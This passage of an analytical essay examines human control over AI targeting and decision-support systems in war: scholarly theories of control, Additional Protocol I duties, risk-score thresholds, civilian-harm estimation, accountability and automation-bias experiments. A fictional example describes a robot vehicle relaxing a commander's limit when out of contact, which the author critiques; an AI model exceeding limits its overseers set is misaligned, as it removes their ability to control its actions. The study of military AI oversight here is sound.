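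An officer who accepts one detection after another without looking at the video meets neither standard. The officer presses the key every time, but neither understands the target nor judges whether this is a good moment to strike it. A defender of the American standard might reply that the judgment that counts is the commander's, exercised in advance by approving a list of targets.

### Extending control to recommendations

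Most theories of meaningful human control concern weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, want to extend the requirement to decision support systems. They start from three reasons for involving a person: the person catches the machine's failures, is accountable for the result, and acts as a moral agent. They call the first the fail-safe role and consider it especially important for support systems.

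With support systems, a person always takes the final decision, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person can be present without being able to do the job. Someone with too little time, too much information and a superior who rewards quick approvals can seldom check or challenge a recommendation. If the person is there to catch failures, someone who cannot catch them does not meet the requirement, even if they formally approve the decision.

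Amoroso and colleagues build their own version on a 2021 position paper by the Red Cross. As they restate it, people must be able to assess whether an autonomous weapon can hit only legitimate military targets, and to intervene. This implies limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an army uses the weapon. With a decision-support system, the immediate danger is that someone will believe something false, so such limits help less. The authors therefore require that people can do four other things: check whether the software's detections are correct, form a considered judgment about its recommendation, work out the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its advice.

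For the launcher, this means the approver can open the original image, think of alternatives to the proposed strike, knows about the houses by the road and can discard the recommendation. All of these take time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between a shortage of time that comes with the situation and one that commanders create. Their example of the first is nuclear early warning, where less than half an hour usually separates launch from impact. Software might detect a launch sooner and so give leaders longer to think. But leaders could not know from its high average accuracy whether a particular alarm was real, and a false one could start a nuclear war. They would have to check it, which might use up all the time the software had saved.

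Their example of a shortage of time that commanders create is Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza, where officers allegedly felt pressure to keep up with the machine. The distinction is useful for judging ordinary strikes. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, nobody can give the approver another ten minutes. The army can allow that time if the launcher is parked in a shed and the staff just want to clear the queue, so it has a much weaker excuse for a hurried approval.

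The extension seems right in principle because it follows from the reasons for wanting a human involved. But the standard doesn't specify how much checking is enough, and much ordinary staff work would also fail a strict version of it. Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow down the gravest decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism. These measures would help, but they don't set a threshold. Amoroso and colleagues also focus on the person who receives the recommendation, while their opponents think much of the control happens elsewhere.

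### Control before anyone sees the target

Armies have always controlled weapons that nobody can steer or recall. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and whoever lays an anti-tank mine may be far away when it explodes. Wood argues that people control weapons that select their own targets "off the loop" (without human oversight after launch) in the same way, through the choices they make in advance.

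He describes an anti-tank weapon that detects shape, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. A responsible user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks are still operating. The user can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and program it never to strike anything with certain markings. A weapon's physical limits also restrict what it can attack, since one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away.

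Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks only the policy loop matters for control. If a commander wants every armoured vehicle in a grid square destroyed, and the weapon destroys them, each hit carries out the commander's will. The weapon may hit a bulldozer by mistake, but a soldier who throws a grenade into a building can also hit someone unexpected, and nobody concludes that the soldier had no control over the grenade.

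Advance control has practical advantages as well as tradition behind it. A commander who sets target criteria, geographic limits and rules of engagement (the orders about when troops may use force) can study maps, consult lawyers and decide when rested, while the officer at the screen may be tired and have only three minutes. Written limits also apply equally to every shift, and investigators can read them afterwards. If the aim is good decisions about force, the last few minutes are not obviously the best time to make them.

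Wood accuses groups such as Article 36 of seeking a ban "in disguise", because requiring direct control over each attack would outlaw missile defences that armies have used for decades. This is a little unfair to Article 36, which accepted in 2013 that limits set in advance can contribute a lot to control. It discussed shells that search a target area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and strike the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. But if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the group wrote, the commander should be able to know what else is at risk. Article 36 added in 2016 that control shrinks as the area and the time grow, and that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. Much of the dispute is therefore about how tight the limits must be.

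### Control by an organisation

Advance control also does not have to come from one commander. Ekelhof argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that people debating autonomous weapons have focused on the wrong moment. She attended targeting courses and exercises, spoke with more than fifty practitioners, and found that choosing a target is a long process involving many people.

In a NATO campaign, human control begins before the military targeting cycle does. The alliance's council sets political objectives and approves broad sets of targets. The force commander turns these into military tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise possible targets, and others work out which weapon or non-lethal measure would have the desired effect. By the time a pilot releases a bomb on a planned target, dozens of people may have had some part in selecting it. Considering only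 what happens in the cockpit would greatly understate the extent of human control.

Ekelhof thinks new technology could increase control by giving staff a better picture of the situation, or reduce it unacceptably if armies introduce it carelessly. She also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff who get lost in the daily routine can fall into "blind target servicing" with no strategy behind it, a risk that exists even without AI.

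Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing control with command. Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat capable machines similarly. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it loses much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They would also secure accountability through the whole military unit and its established doctrine and norms, instead of relying on one person's ability to override the machine. Their proposal covers all military AI, including systems that are not weapons.

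The worked example is fictional and involves no strike. A robot vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no signal. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall purpose was to save the soldier. The message gets through partway through the detour, and the commander approves.

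Most people would want an ambulance to behave like this, but it is a worrying model for strikes because the software relaxed a limit just when nobody could reach the commander. If the purpose is to stop the launchers and the limit is that no strike may land within 200 metres of a house, software that may relax limits to serve the purpose could relax that one too. The commander can still stop a detour halfway, but approving a missile strike afterwards serves no useful purpose. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act within certified bounds, so an army could make some limits absolute. For strikes, it would have to do so at least for the limits that protect civilians.

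Mission command among people also relies on things that machines lack. A lieutenant who exceeds an order shares the commander's training, knows which limits must never be crossed and can be court-martialled. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust in mission command has no equivalent with a machine. In its place they offer one-way confidence based on tested performance, which may be enough for a task such as driving round a tree.

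### When do advance limits settle what will be struck?

Wood's argument is difficult to use in defense of Maven because he does not extend it to decision support. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. He fears that support systems are often "will-offloading", because the machine makes a recommendation first and the person defers to it. He thinks such offloading can do as much harm as an autonomous weapon, or more, though he accepts that good design and training can prevent it.

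Wood considers the objection that people also set parameters for support systems. He answers that autonomous weapons differ in kind because their users must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the user of a support system gets involved after the software has produced its output. This distinction seems too strong, since a commander who approves a list of targets and a standard of evidence has also thought ahead, and a lazy user can launch an autonomous weapon without thinking the engagement through. For both, the important question is whether the limits determine what will be struck.

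The limits leave the choice of target to the commander if, before the strike, the commander can tell what sort of thing would fit them at that place and time, and would want every such thing struck. They leave the choice to software if fitting them depends on an inference the commander has not made and could not predict. The table compares tight and loose versions of the same limits.

| Limit | Settles what will be struck | Leaves the choice to software |
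|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Rocket launchers, which the sensors can tell from everything else in the area | "Members of the opposing army", as a risk score defines them |
| Area | An empty valley that staff have just surveyed | A busy city district |
| Time | The next ten minutes | Until somebody cancels the order |
| Number | Every launcher in the area | The five most important of fifty |
| Power to change the limits | The commander alone | The software, if it calculates that the mission needs a change |

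A single loose limit can leave a commander with little control over who is attacked, even when the other limits are tight. For example, a commander might allow strikes for only ten minutes, in one district of 50,000 people, on anyone with a risk score of seven or more. The commander chose the threshold but could not name one person who meets it, because the scoring model determines who does. Lowering the threshold to six might add hundreds more people.

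Wood's grenade comparison does not help here, because it concerns control over the weapon. By his account, even someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and merely uses it with gross negligence. That is a fair use of "control", but it leaves open whether anybody decided to strike the people in the district in particular, which is the question that matters to them.

How much the approver has to do therefore depends on what the commander has already decided. A quick approval loses little when the target is a confirmed launcher in an empty valley, because hardly anything is left to decide. With the risk score, the approver's own examination of each person is the only substantive human control left. An army that uses its advance limits to justify quick approvals needs limits that leave the approver little to decide. It can check this beforehand by asking what else in the area would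 meet them.

The appeal to the whole organisation also needs qualifying. Ekelhof's long process fits planned targets best, and DiNapoli notes that American forces use a shorter cycle for unexpected ones. If a drone spots our launcher at noon, the council and the force commander may have approved launchers as a category, but nobody has vetted this one. Fast software is particularly attractive for such unexpected targets.

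Spreading control among many people also requires enough people to share it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. She uses the figure to show how much happens before anyone fires, but it also shows where software can displace human judgment, since Maven and similar systems speed up intelligence work. When a cell of 20 does the work of 2,000, far fewer people share control. Some of the 2,000 only copied coordinates from one screen to another, and losing that work need not matter, but others might have recognised the water truck.

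Even a large staff can fail if its knowledge never comes together. Article 36 accepted that information may come from many people and machines, but insisted that it must at some point "coalesce" so that somebody can make an informed judgment. Suppose the analyst doubts the label, the weapons officer knows about the houses, and the commander, who could cancel the strike, hears about neither. Then no one person knows enough to refuse the strike, even though the organisation as a whole does.

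## Who makes the legal judgments when software prepares the strike?

The laws of war require somebody to bring the relevant facts together before an attack, so an army can break the law even when its staff collectively know all of them. Most of the written rules on this are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It predates AI targeting and makes no exception for it. The treaty places general duties on the parties to a conflict and the most detailed duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

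### What the treaty requires

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, under which the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

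Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher will almost always meet both conditions, but a house usually will not. If there is doubt about whether fighters are using a house, the attacker must presume that they are not.

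Article 57 turns these principles into tasks. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

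The attackers must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. So if Maven ranks a fast jet first, an officer still has to consider whether the slower drone, with its smaller missile, would spare the houses by the road.

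As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Several of the states whose wars feature most in the debate about targeting software are therefore not parties to the treaty.

States that have not ratified the Protocol are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. It covers much of the same ground. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities have customary parallels, which apply both in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups. Blanchard and Bruun list customary rules for distinction, proportionality and precautions. Not ratifying the Protocol mostly gives states room to argue about details, but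 some of those details matter a lot, including the American rule on doubtful cases, discussed later.

The phrase "those who plan or decide" does not specify how far down the chain of command the duties reach. Some states declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a specific level. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) in Sanremo, one speaker saw no basis in the treaty for that limit. He said the duty depends on authority and practical capability, and usually continues until the attack is carried out, and sometimes during it. On this view, an analyst who can reject a label has some duty to verify it, and a pilot who sees a bus and can still hold fire must do so.

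The duty to cancel also creates a problem for systems in which approval sends the fire command straight to a weapon. The treaty requires cancellation once a mistake "becomes apparent", but somebody must still be watching to notice the mistake. An army that removes the last person with a view of the target is still bound by the duty and is more likely to breach it. If it used to keep somebody there, it will struggle to argue that doing so was not feasible.

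### The reasonable commander

Few of these duties come with a measurable standard. Lawyers usually ask whether a reasonable commander, with the training and experience the job requires, could have made the same decision in the same circumstances with the information available at the time. An honest belief is not enough if it was unreasonable. A commander also did not act unlawfully merely because a family walked into the road two seconds before the missile arrived and was killed.

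States have protected this allowance for circumstances. A 1989 declaration, reproduced by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), interprets "feasible" in the Protocol as feasible with the information and means available at the time. The US Department of War likewise referred to "good-faith assessments of the information available" when it announced a revision of its *Law of War Manual* in 2023.

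Software makes it harder to determine what information was available to a commander. Suppose the screen labels an object "launcher", but live video one click away would show that it is a water tank. The video is available, and a reasonable commander with a minute to spare would open it. The case is harder if the developer knows that the model confuses launchers with water tanks in dusty weather. If nobody has told the commander, that information is available to the army that bought the model but not to the commander. A reasonable commander need not understand a neural network, any more than a radar's circuits, but would want to know how often the model is wrong in similar conditions.

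In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, described how little time and information a commander might have when authorizing a strike. In its hypothetical case, a coalition partner's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty to give advice. The commander authorizes the strike and it goes well, but the article treats this as luck. It argues that the reasonable commander test still applies, but that published Australian doctrine does not yet establish what the test requires when AI wrote the recommendation.

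The lack of a written standard matters because a court or an inquiry would look partly at training, doctrine and normal practice to decide what a reasonable commander does. If approval within ninety seconds becomes normal practice, commanders could cite each other's conduct as proof that it is reasonable. That argument should fail, since a reasonable commander is not just an average one. But the longer an army goes without a written standard, the more its habits will determine what counts as reasonable.

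### When a score settles who is a fighter

The rule of distinction is harder to apply to people than to trucks. Soldiers in a war between states usually wear uniforms, but an army fighting an armed group often has to use phone records, movements and contacts to infer who is a fighter. Software can make the same inference about a whole population.

The legal categories depend on what a person is and does, while a score measures how closely someone's data resembles the data of known fighters. The two overlap, since a man who receives orders in a fighters' chat group is probably a fighter. But his landlord, his cousin and the doctor who treats his unit may also call him every day, and those calls don't make any of them a lawful target. In Airwars' fictional strike, Christo's score was evidence about him, but once it passed the threshold, he was counted as a member of the opposing army.

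The choice of threshold can greatly change who is on the list. Suppose 500 of a district's 50,000 people are fighters, and a score of seven or more picks out 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. The system would list 450 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people on an apparently accurate list would be civilians. Now suppose the army raises the threshold to nine, which picks out 60 percent of the fighters and 0.2 percent of the civilians. The new list, with 300 fighters and 99 civilians, is much better, but about a quarter of the people on it are still civilians, and it leaves out 150 fighters who were on the first list.

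Whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt the army will accept about each person. Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. It gives no percentage, and armies do not read it as requiring certainty, which hardly any strike could meet. But if all the attacker knows is that there is a one-in-four chance the person is a civilian, it is hard to see how there could be no doubt.

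The United States long rejected such a presumption. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Pentagon's manual had warned that defenders might exploit it and stop separating their forces from civilians. The 2023 revision reversed this position. The new text, quoted in another post in the series, requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

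The difference in wording could matter for software. Under the Protocol, the person is treated as a civilian while doubt remains, but under the manual the presumption ends once information indicates otherwise. An officer might argue that a label with a confidence of 0.94 is such information. But the manual also calls the presumption only a starting point for good-faith judgment, and an officer who knows that a quarter of the list is wrong and strikes on the label alone would have trouble showing that they exercised it.

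A threshold also hides uncertainty from the approver. If the screen shows only "member", a person who scored seven looks the same as one who scored ten, and the approver may feel no doubt. That lack of doubt is a poor legal excuse if the army knows the list has an error rate, but it helps explain how a conscientious officer could approve an unlawful strike.

So the approver still has a duty to verify this particular person. They need to check what the score is based on and whether the information is current, because a phone can change hands. They also need evidence that the score did not already use, and three reports derived from the same phone count as one source. The Cove proposes that a legal officer first ask whether the target is lawful on the verification the unit holds "independent of the AI". How often approvers catch a wrong label when they look again is an empirical question.

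The duty to verify covers only feasible checks, so an approver who has no time for another check does not breach it by going without one. But the rule on doubt still applies, and an officer who cannot resolve a real doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If planners chose the short window, they are also bound to do everything feasible, because the duty covers those who plan an attack.

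### How armies estimate civilian harm

Even when the target is lawful, the attackers have to consider who else might be hurt. Armies do this with a method called collateral damage estimation. Software or staff work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments will reach, identify the buildings within that distance, and use surveillance or population tables to estimate how many people will be inside at the hour of the strike. They then estimate the chance that each person will die.

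In simplified form, the expected number of deaths is the number of people in each building multiplied by their chance of being killed, summed over all the buildings. Suppose two houses stand near the target, each with five people inside at night. If people in the nearer house have a 60 percent chance of being killed and those in the farther house have a 20 percent chance, the estimate is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 deaths. If each house has two people inside by day, the daytime estimate is 1.6. A smaller missile that reaches only the nearer house, and gives its occupants a 20 percent chance of death, lowers the nighttime estimate to 1.

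A casualty estimate is useful because it shows planners how many lives a different hour or weapon would save, but it can be unreliable. The tables describe a typical night, so they don't account for an event such as a wedding. The estimates often leave out secondary explosions, such as rockets exploding in a burning truck, and the later effects of losing a clinic or a water supply. An average can also hide the risk of a much higher toll. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing forty people has the same expected toll, four, as one that will almost certainly kill four.

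A count of deaths covers only part of what the law requires attackers to consider. Article 57 also includes injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Attackers must weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, which has no natural unit. The treaty gives no formula for weighing rockets destroyed against lives lost, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case. Better software can improve the estimate of harm, but even a perfectly accurate estimate would not determine whether the harm is excessive.

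### The same estimate, different strikes

Suppose an army tells its software to pass any strike expected to kill up to five civilians and to refer all others to a senior commander. The table shows three strikes under this limit.

| | Major rocket depot | Low-ranking fighter at home | Launcher about to fire at a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Result under the limit | Passes | Passes | Goes to a senior commander |
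| Military advantage | Destroys 300 rockets that the enemy plans to fire this week | Removes one guard whom his unit can replace tomorrow | Stops a salvo within minutes |
| Likely answer to the legal question | Probably not excessive | Very probably excessive | Quite possibly not excessive |

The software treats the first two strikes alike because both times it compares four deaths with a limit of five. The law requires weighing four deaths against the loss of a major depot in the first strike and against the loss of one guard in the second, and judging one does not settle the other. The software treats the third strike differently because of the limit, though that strike may well be lawful.

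An estimate within the limit can also distract planners from first asking whether they could carry out the strike with less harm to civilians. Suppose the depot's workers leave at six, and the enemy will not move the rockets before midnight. If waiting until seven would cut the estimated civilian deaths from four to one without any military disadvantage, then a strike at noon breaches the duty to minimise civilian harm, even if four deaths would not have been excessive. If the guard walks to his post alone every morning, there may be a way to strike with an estimate of zero, but a planner who starts by asking whether the estimate is below five has little reason to look for it.

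Real limits had a narrower purpose than the one in this example. The United States used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from higher up. It was sometimes zero and reportedly as high as thirty, and the Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018. Israel reportedly used its own limits in Gaza. A cut-off value makes sense as a rule about who decides, because it sends the strikes with the highest expected toll to senior people. It becomes a problem when officers treat an expected toll below the limit as permission to strike.

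In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a note for a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government, Dorsey's (2025) main concern about careless use of decision support is the risk to commanders' legal judgment. She argues that armies had already begun to turn legal judgments into numbers, through casualty models, blast calculations, risk matrices and cut-off values, and that AI does this faster and on a larger scale. As commanders rely more on its outputs, they may become less able to judge for themselves, and may reach decisions that an algorithm seems to justify but the law forbids. She thinks that calling these systems mere tools has led people to underestimate this risk.

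The historical part of the argument is convincing, and the example of the two strikes shows that the legal danger is real. A number can also influence people who intend to think for themselves, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who first sees "limit: 5" may find four acceptable, but might have been shocked by four if the screen had shown no limit. However, her claim that commanders' judgment will weaken over time is a psychological prediction, which a legal analysis cannot establish.

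Defenders of the software reply that it informs the judgment and does not replace it. Dorsey partly agrees, writing that such tools can improve awareness of a situation and even help to protect civilians. Defenders could add that a program can do the calculation for the two houses with ten weapons at six different hours in a few seconds, which an officer working by hand could not. If the law requires all feasible precautions, an army that has such a program and doesn't use it may have to justify that choice. People without software also guess badly about who is in a house.

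This reply works well for precautions and for the estimate of harm. It is much weaker for the final comparison, because the software has no measure of whether a depot is worth four lives. The army can use the estimate of four deaths, but it still has to make that judgment.

### Has the decision moved to the machine?

Blanchard and Bruun report that humans, both states and individuals, are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They add that the law does not forbid people to rely on automated tools for parts of the assessment. How far people may rely on these tools is still unclear. Blanchard and Bruun think diplomats can borrow from the longer debate about autonomous weapons, where governments broadly accept that people must keep some real agency.

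Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not that a human perform it, and expect that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. This argument has merit, because civilians benefit from correct decisions whoever makes them. But it is hard to reconcile with the text, which is addressed to "those who plan or decide" and backed by criminal penalties that only make sense for people. More importantly, it does not justify a preset limit, because a program that only checks whether four is below a limit of five is not performing the analysis that Article 57 requires.

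The answer depends on how the approver uses the output. If an officer treats a score as one piece of evidence, checks it against another source and weighs the harm against what this strike would achieve, the software has taken over only some of the searching. If the officer treats "seven or above" as proof and "five or below" as permission, the people who set those thresholds, rather than the software, have made part of the decision. They made a general choice about thousands of possible cases, often before anyone had heard of this man or his house.

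A general choice is sometimes enough, as it is for launchers in an empty valley. It is not enough for the guard at home. Although everyone completed their own step properly, nobody made the comparison that Article 57 requires. The person who set the limit never compared four deaths with the loss of this guard, the software was not built to make that comparison, and the approver thought somebody already had.

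### Who answers for a wrong strike?

The approver is the easiest person to identify but would be difficult to convict. Article 85 of the Protocol lists grave breaches, which count as war crimes. Attacking civilians is one if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. A disproportionate attack is one if the attacker acts wilfully and "in the knowledge" that the civilian harm will be excessive. An approver who honestly believed that the water truck was a launcher did not wilfully attack civilians. This mistake is not a grave breach, though it may still breach the duty to verify, and the army may discipline the officer for carelessness.

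The less an approver checks, the less they know, and the harder it is to prove that they knew. Lawyers disagree about how far "wilfully" covers recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. If it covers this kind of conduct, an officer who knew that a quarter of the list was wrong, and still approved name after name without opening a file, could be convicted of a war crime. If the prosecution must show that the officer meant to hit civilians, the same conduct might not be punishable as a war crime.

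Software can also make it easier to prove what an officer knew. If the log records that for a minute the officer's screen displayed an estimate of twenty deaths and a note that the target was a guard, the officer will find it hard to claim ignorance. A paper process might have left no trace of what the officer read.

Commanders who plan an attack or set its terms owe the duties in Article 57 directly. They can also be responsible for what their subordinates do. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure their forces know the rules and to act when they learn of breaches.

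Command responsibility fits targeting software imperfectly, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach. But the officers who use it are subordinates, and failing to verify a target is a breach even when it is not a crime. A commander might set a pace of eighteen seconds per target and read a weekly report showing that the team approved all 1,000 recommendations. There might be an innocent explanation, but a commander who never asked for one would find it hard to deny having information that gave reason to suspect the team had stopped verifying targets. The Cove describes the opposite difficulty, in which an Australian commander may have to answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed", from a partner's system that they cannot fully audit.

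A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime, so nobody has to prove what the officer at the screen believed. State responsibility therefore best fits failures spread across many people. States also have duties before and after a strike. ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) explains that serious violations are war crimes under customary law in every kind of armed conflict, and that states must investigate alleged cases. Parties to the Protocol must give their courts universal jurisdiction over grave breaches, the power to try them wherever they happened.

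The Protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders and to supervise how their forces carry out the rules, though the United States is not a party to it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped to limit harm to civilians. The organisation sees this as a deliberate weakening of legal protections. The changes do not show that any particular commander lacked advice, but they remove people who could have noticed a wrong threshold or estimate at a time when the software is producing more of both.

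Enforcement against states is weak. The Protocol created a fact-finding commission that can investigate alleged grave breaches, but by June 2024 only 76 states had accepted its authority in advance, according to the ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). In other cases, the commission needs the consent of the state concerned. In practice, much depends on whether an army is willing to investigate itself and publish its findings.

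Suppliers have the least exposure under these rules. Palantir's Louis Mosley told the BBC that responsibility for how armed forces use Maven's output must always remain "with the military organisation", according to MyJoyOnline. Under Article 57, this is mostly right, since a company that sells a general tool does not plan or decide on an attack. It is less clearly right about a company engineer who sits with the targeting team, as one did in Qatar, if that engineer adjusts a threshold during an operation and so helps to choose targets. Commanders must also prevent breaches by "other persons under their control", which could include such an engineer. Working for a contractor does not make individual employees immune from prosecution, although a prosecutor would again have to prove what they knew.

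The BBC also asked the Pentagon who would be held responsible if something went wrong with systems like Maven. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

Blanchard and Bruun identify two obstacles to answering this question. The first is that it can be hard to explain why complex software produced a particular output. The second, which they call the "many hands problem", is that many people contribute to that output, from designers to users. With decision support, the many hands problem can start early in the targeting process, long before anyone considers a strike, so anyone tracing a strike back from its approval may have to examine months of choices about data and thresholds.

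The law therefore tends to protect approvers from conviction for war crimes but from little else. Like the crew of the *John S. McCain*, a targeting officer could take the blame for the failings of a system that others designed. The officer's name is on the approval, and disciplining an officer for carelessness requires far less proof than showing that a general knew the pace was too fast. To hold the people with more power over the outcome responsible, investigators need records that an approval log does not contain: who chose the threshold, what error rate the developer reported, who received that report, and who decided that eighteen seconds was enough.

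## Does a human approver catch the software's mistakes?

An approver who has a duty to verify a target can still fail to notice that it is the wrong one. Evidence on this comes from psychologists' tests of how people respond to wrong advice from machines, and from air-defence crews' decades of work with automated recommendations. A worked example shows what we need to measure.

### What approval adds

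In this invented example, an army is fighting in a region with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. That gives 27,000 correct flags and 9,700 wrong ones, so 74 percent of the flags are correct before anybody reviews them. Reviewers then either reject each flag or approve it as a target. The table shows the result for different reviewers.

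| What the reviewers reject | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 2% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones | 26,460 | 7,760 | 77% |
| 2% of right flags and 90% of wrong ones | 26,460 | 970 | 96% |
| 50% of right flags and 50% of wrong ones | 13,500 | 4,850 | 74% |

Reviewers who catch 20 percent of the wrong flags barely improve on the software's list, even though a person has authorized every target. They come close to what Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls an "ornamental" human in the loop. Reviewers who reject fighters and civilians at the same rate produce a list no more accurate than the software's, even if they look strict because they reject half of all flags.

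The same calculation works for any list. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right before review, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject (the catch rate), and *r* the share of right flags that they reject by mistake. The share of approved targets that are right is then:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

Review multiplies the ratio of right to wrong targets by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*). If *r* is 2 percent, a catch rate *c* of 20 percent multiplies the ratio by about 1.2, and one of 90 percent multiplies it by 9.8. If *c* and *r* are equal, review shortens the list but doesn't change the ratio.

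As long as reviewers seldom reject correct flags, the catch rate, which is the share of wrongly flagged people whom reviewers take off the list, measures what approval adds. The accuracy of the final list does not. Software that wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of civilians would produce a list that was 93 percent right without any review, so an army that reported 93 percent accuracy would not have shown that its reviewers caught any mistakes.

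Measured catch rates are hard to find, but *EduPanel* (2026) reports one for AI ratings of teaching videos. Researchers planted errors among the ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. Although their task was to check the AI, the experts caught only 44 percent of the planted errors overall and 51 percent of the false positives, the kind most like a wrong flag. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Reviewers with the same rates would approve 24,300 fighters and 4,753 civilians from the invented list, so 84 percent of their targets would be right. Targeting officers may perform differently from education experts, but an army could measure its own catch rate by planting errors, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes for military operators.

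### Cadets and the public

The best evidence from a military group is a fairly close but indirect measure of how often people catch the software's mistakes. It uses a task that Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, the adults changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. A little knowledge of AI seemed to make them more willing to follow its advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. But half of the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

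Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the experiment for a little course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

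Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that counted, they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After they answered, they usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

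To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These rounds include those with correct advice, about half the total, so wrong advice misled people at a higher rate. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

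By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the machine's advice. This is good evidence against the view that soldiers will accept whatever is on the screen. But the cadets probably caught fewer than 92 percent of the machine's errors, because participants did not count as biased if their first answer was already wrong and the machine then gave the same answer. A targeting officer in that position would approve the wrong target. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, even with no time limit, so they probably made the same mistake as the machine fairly often.

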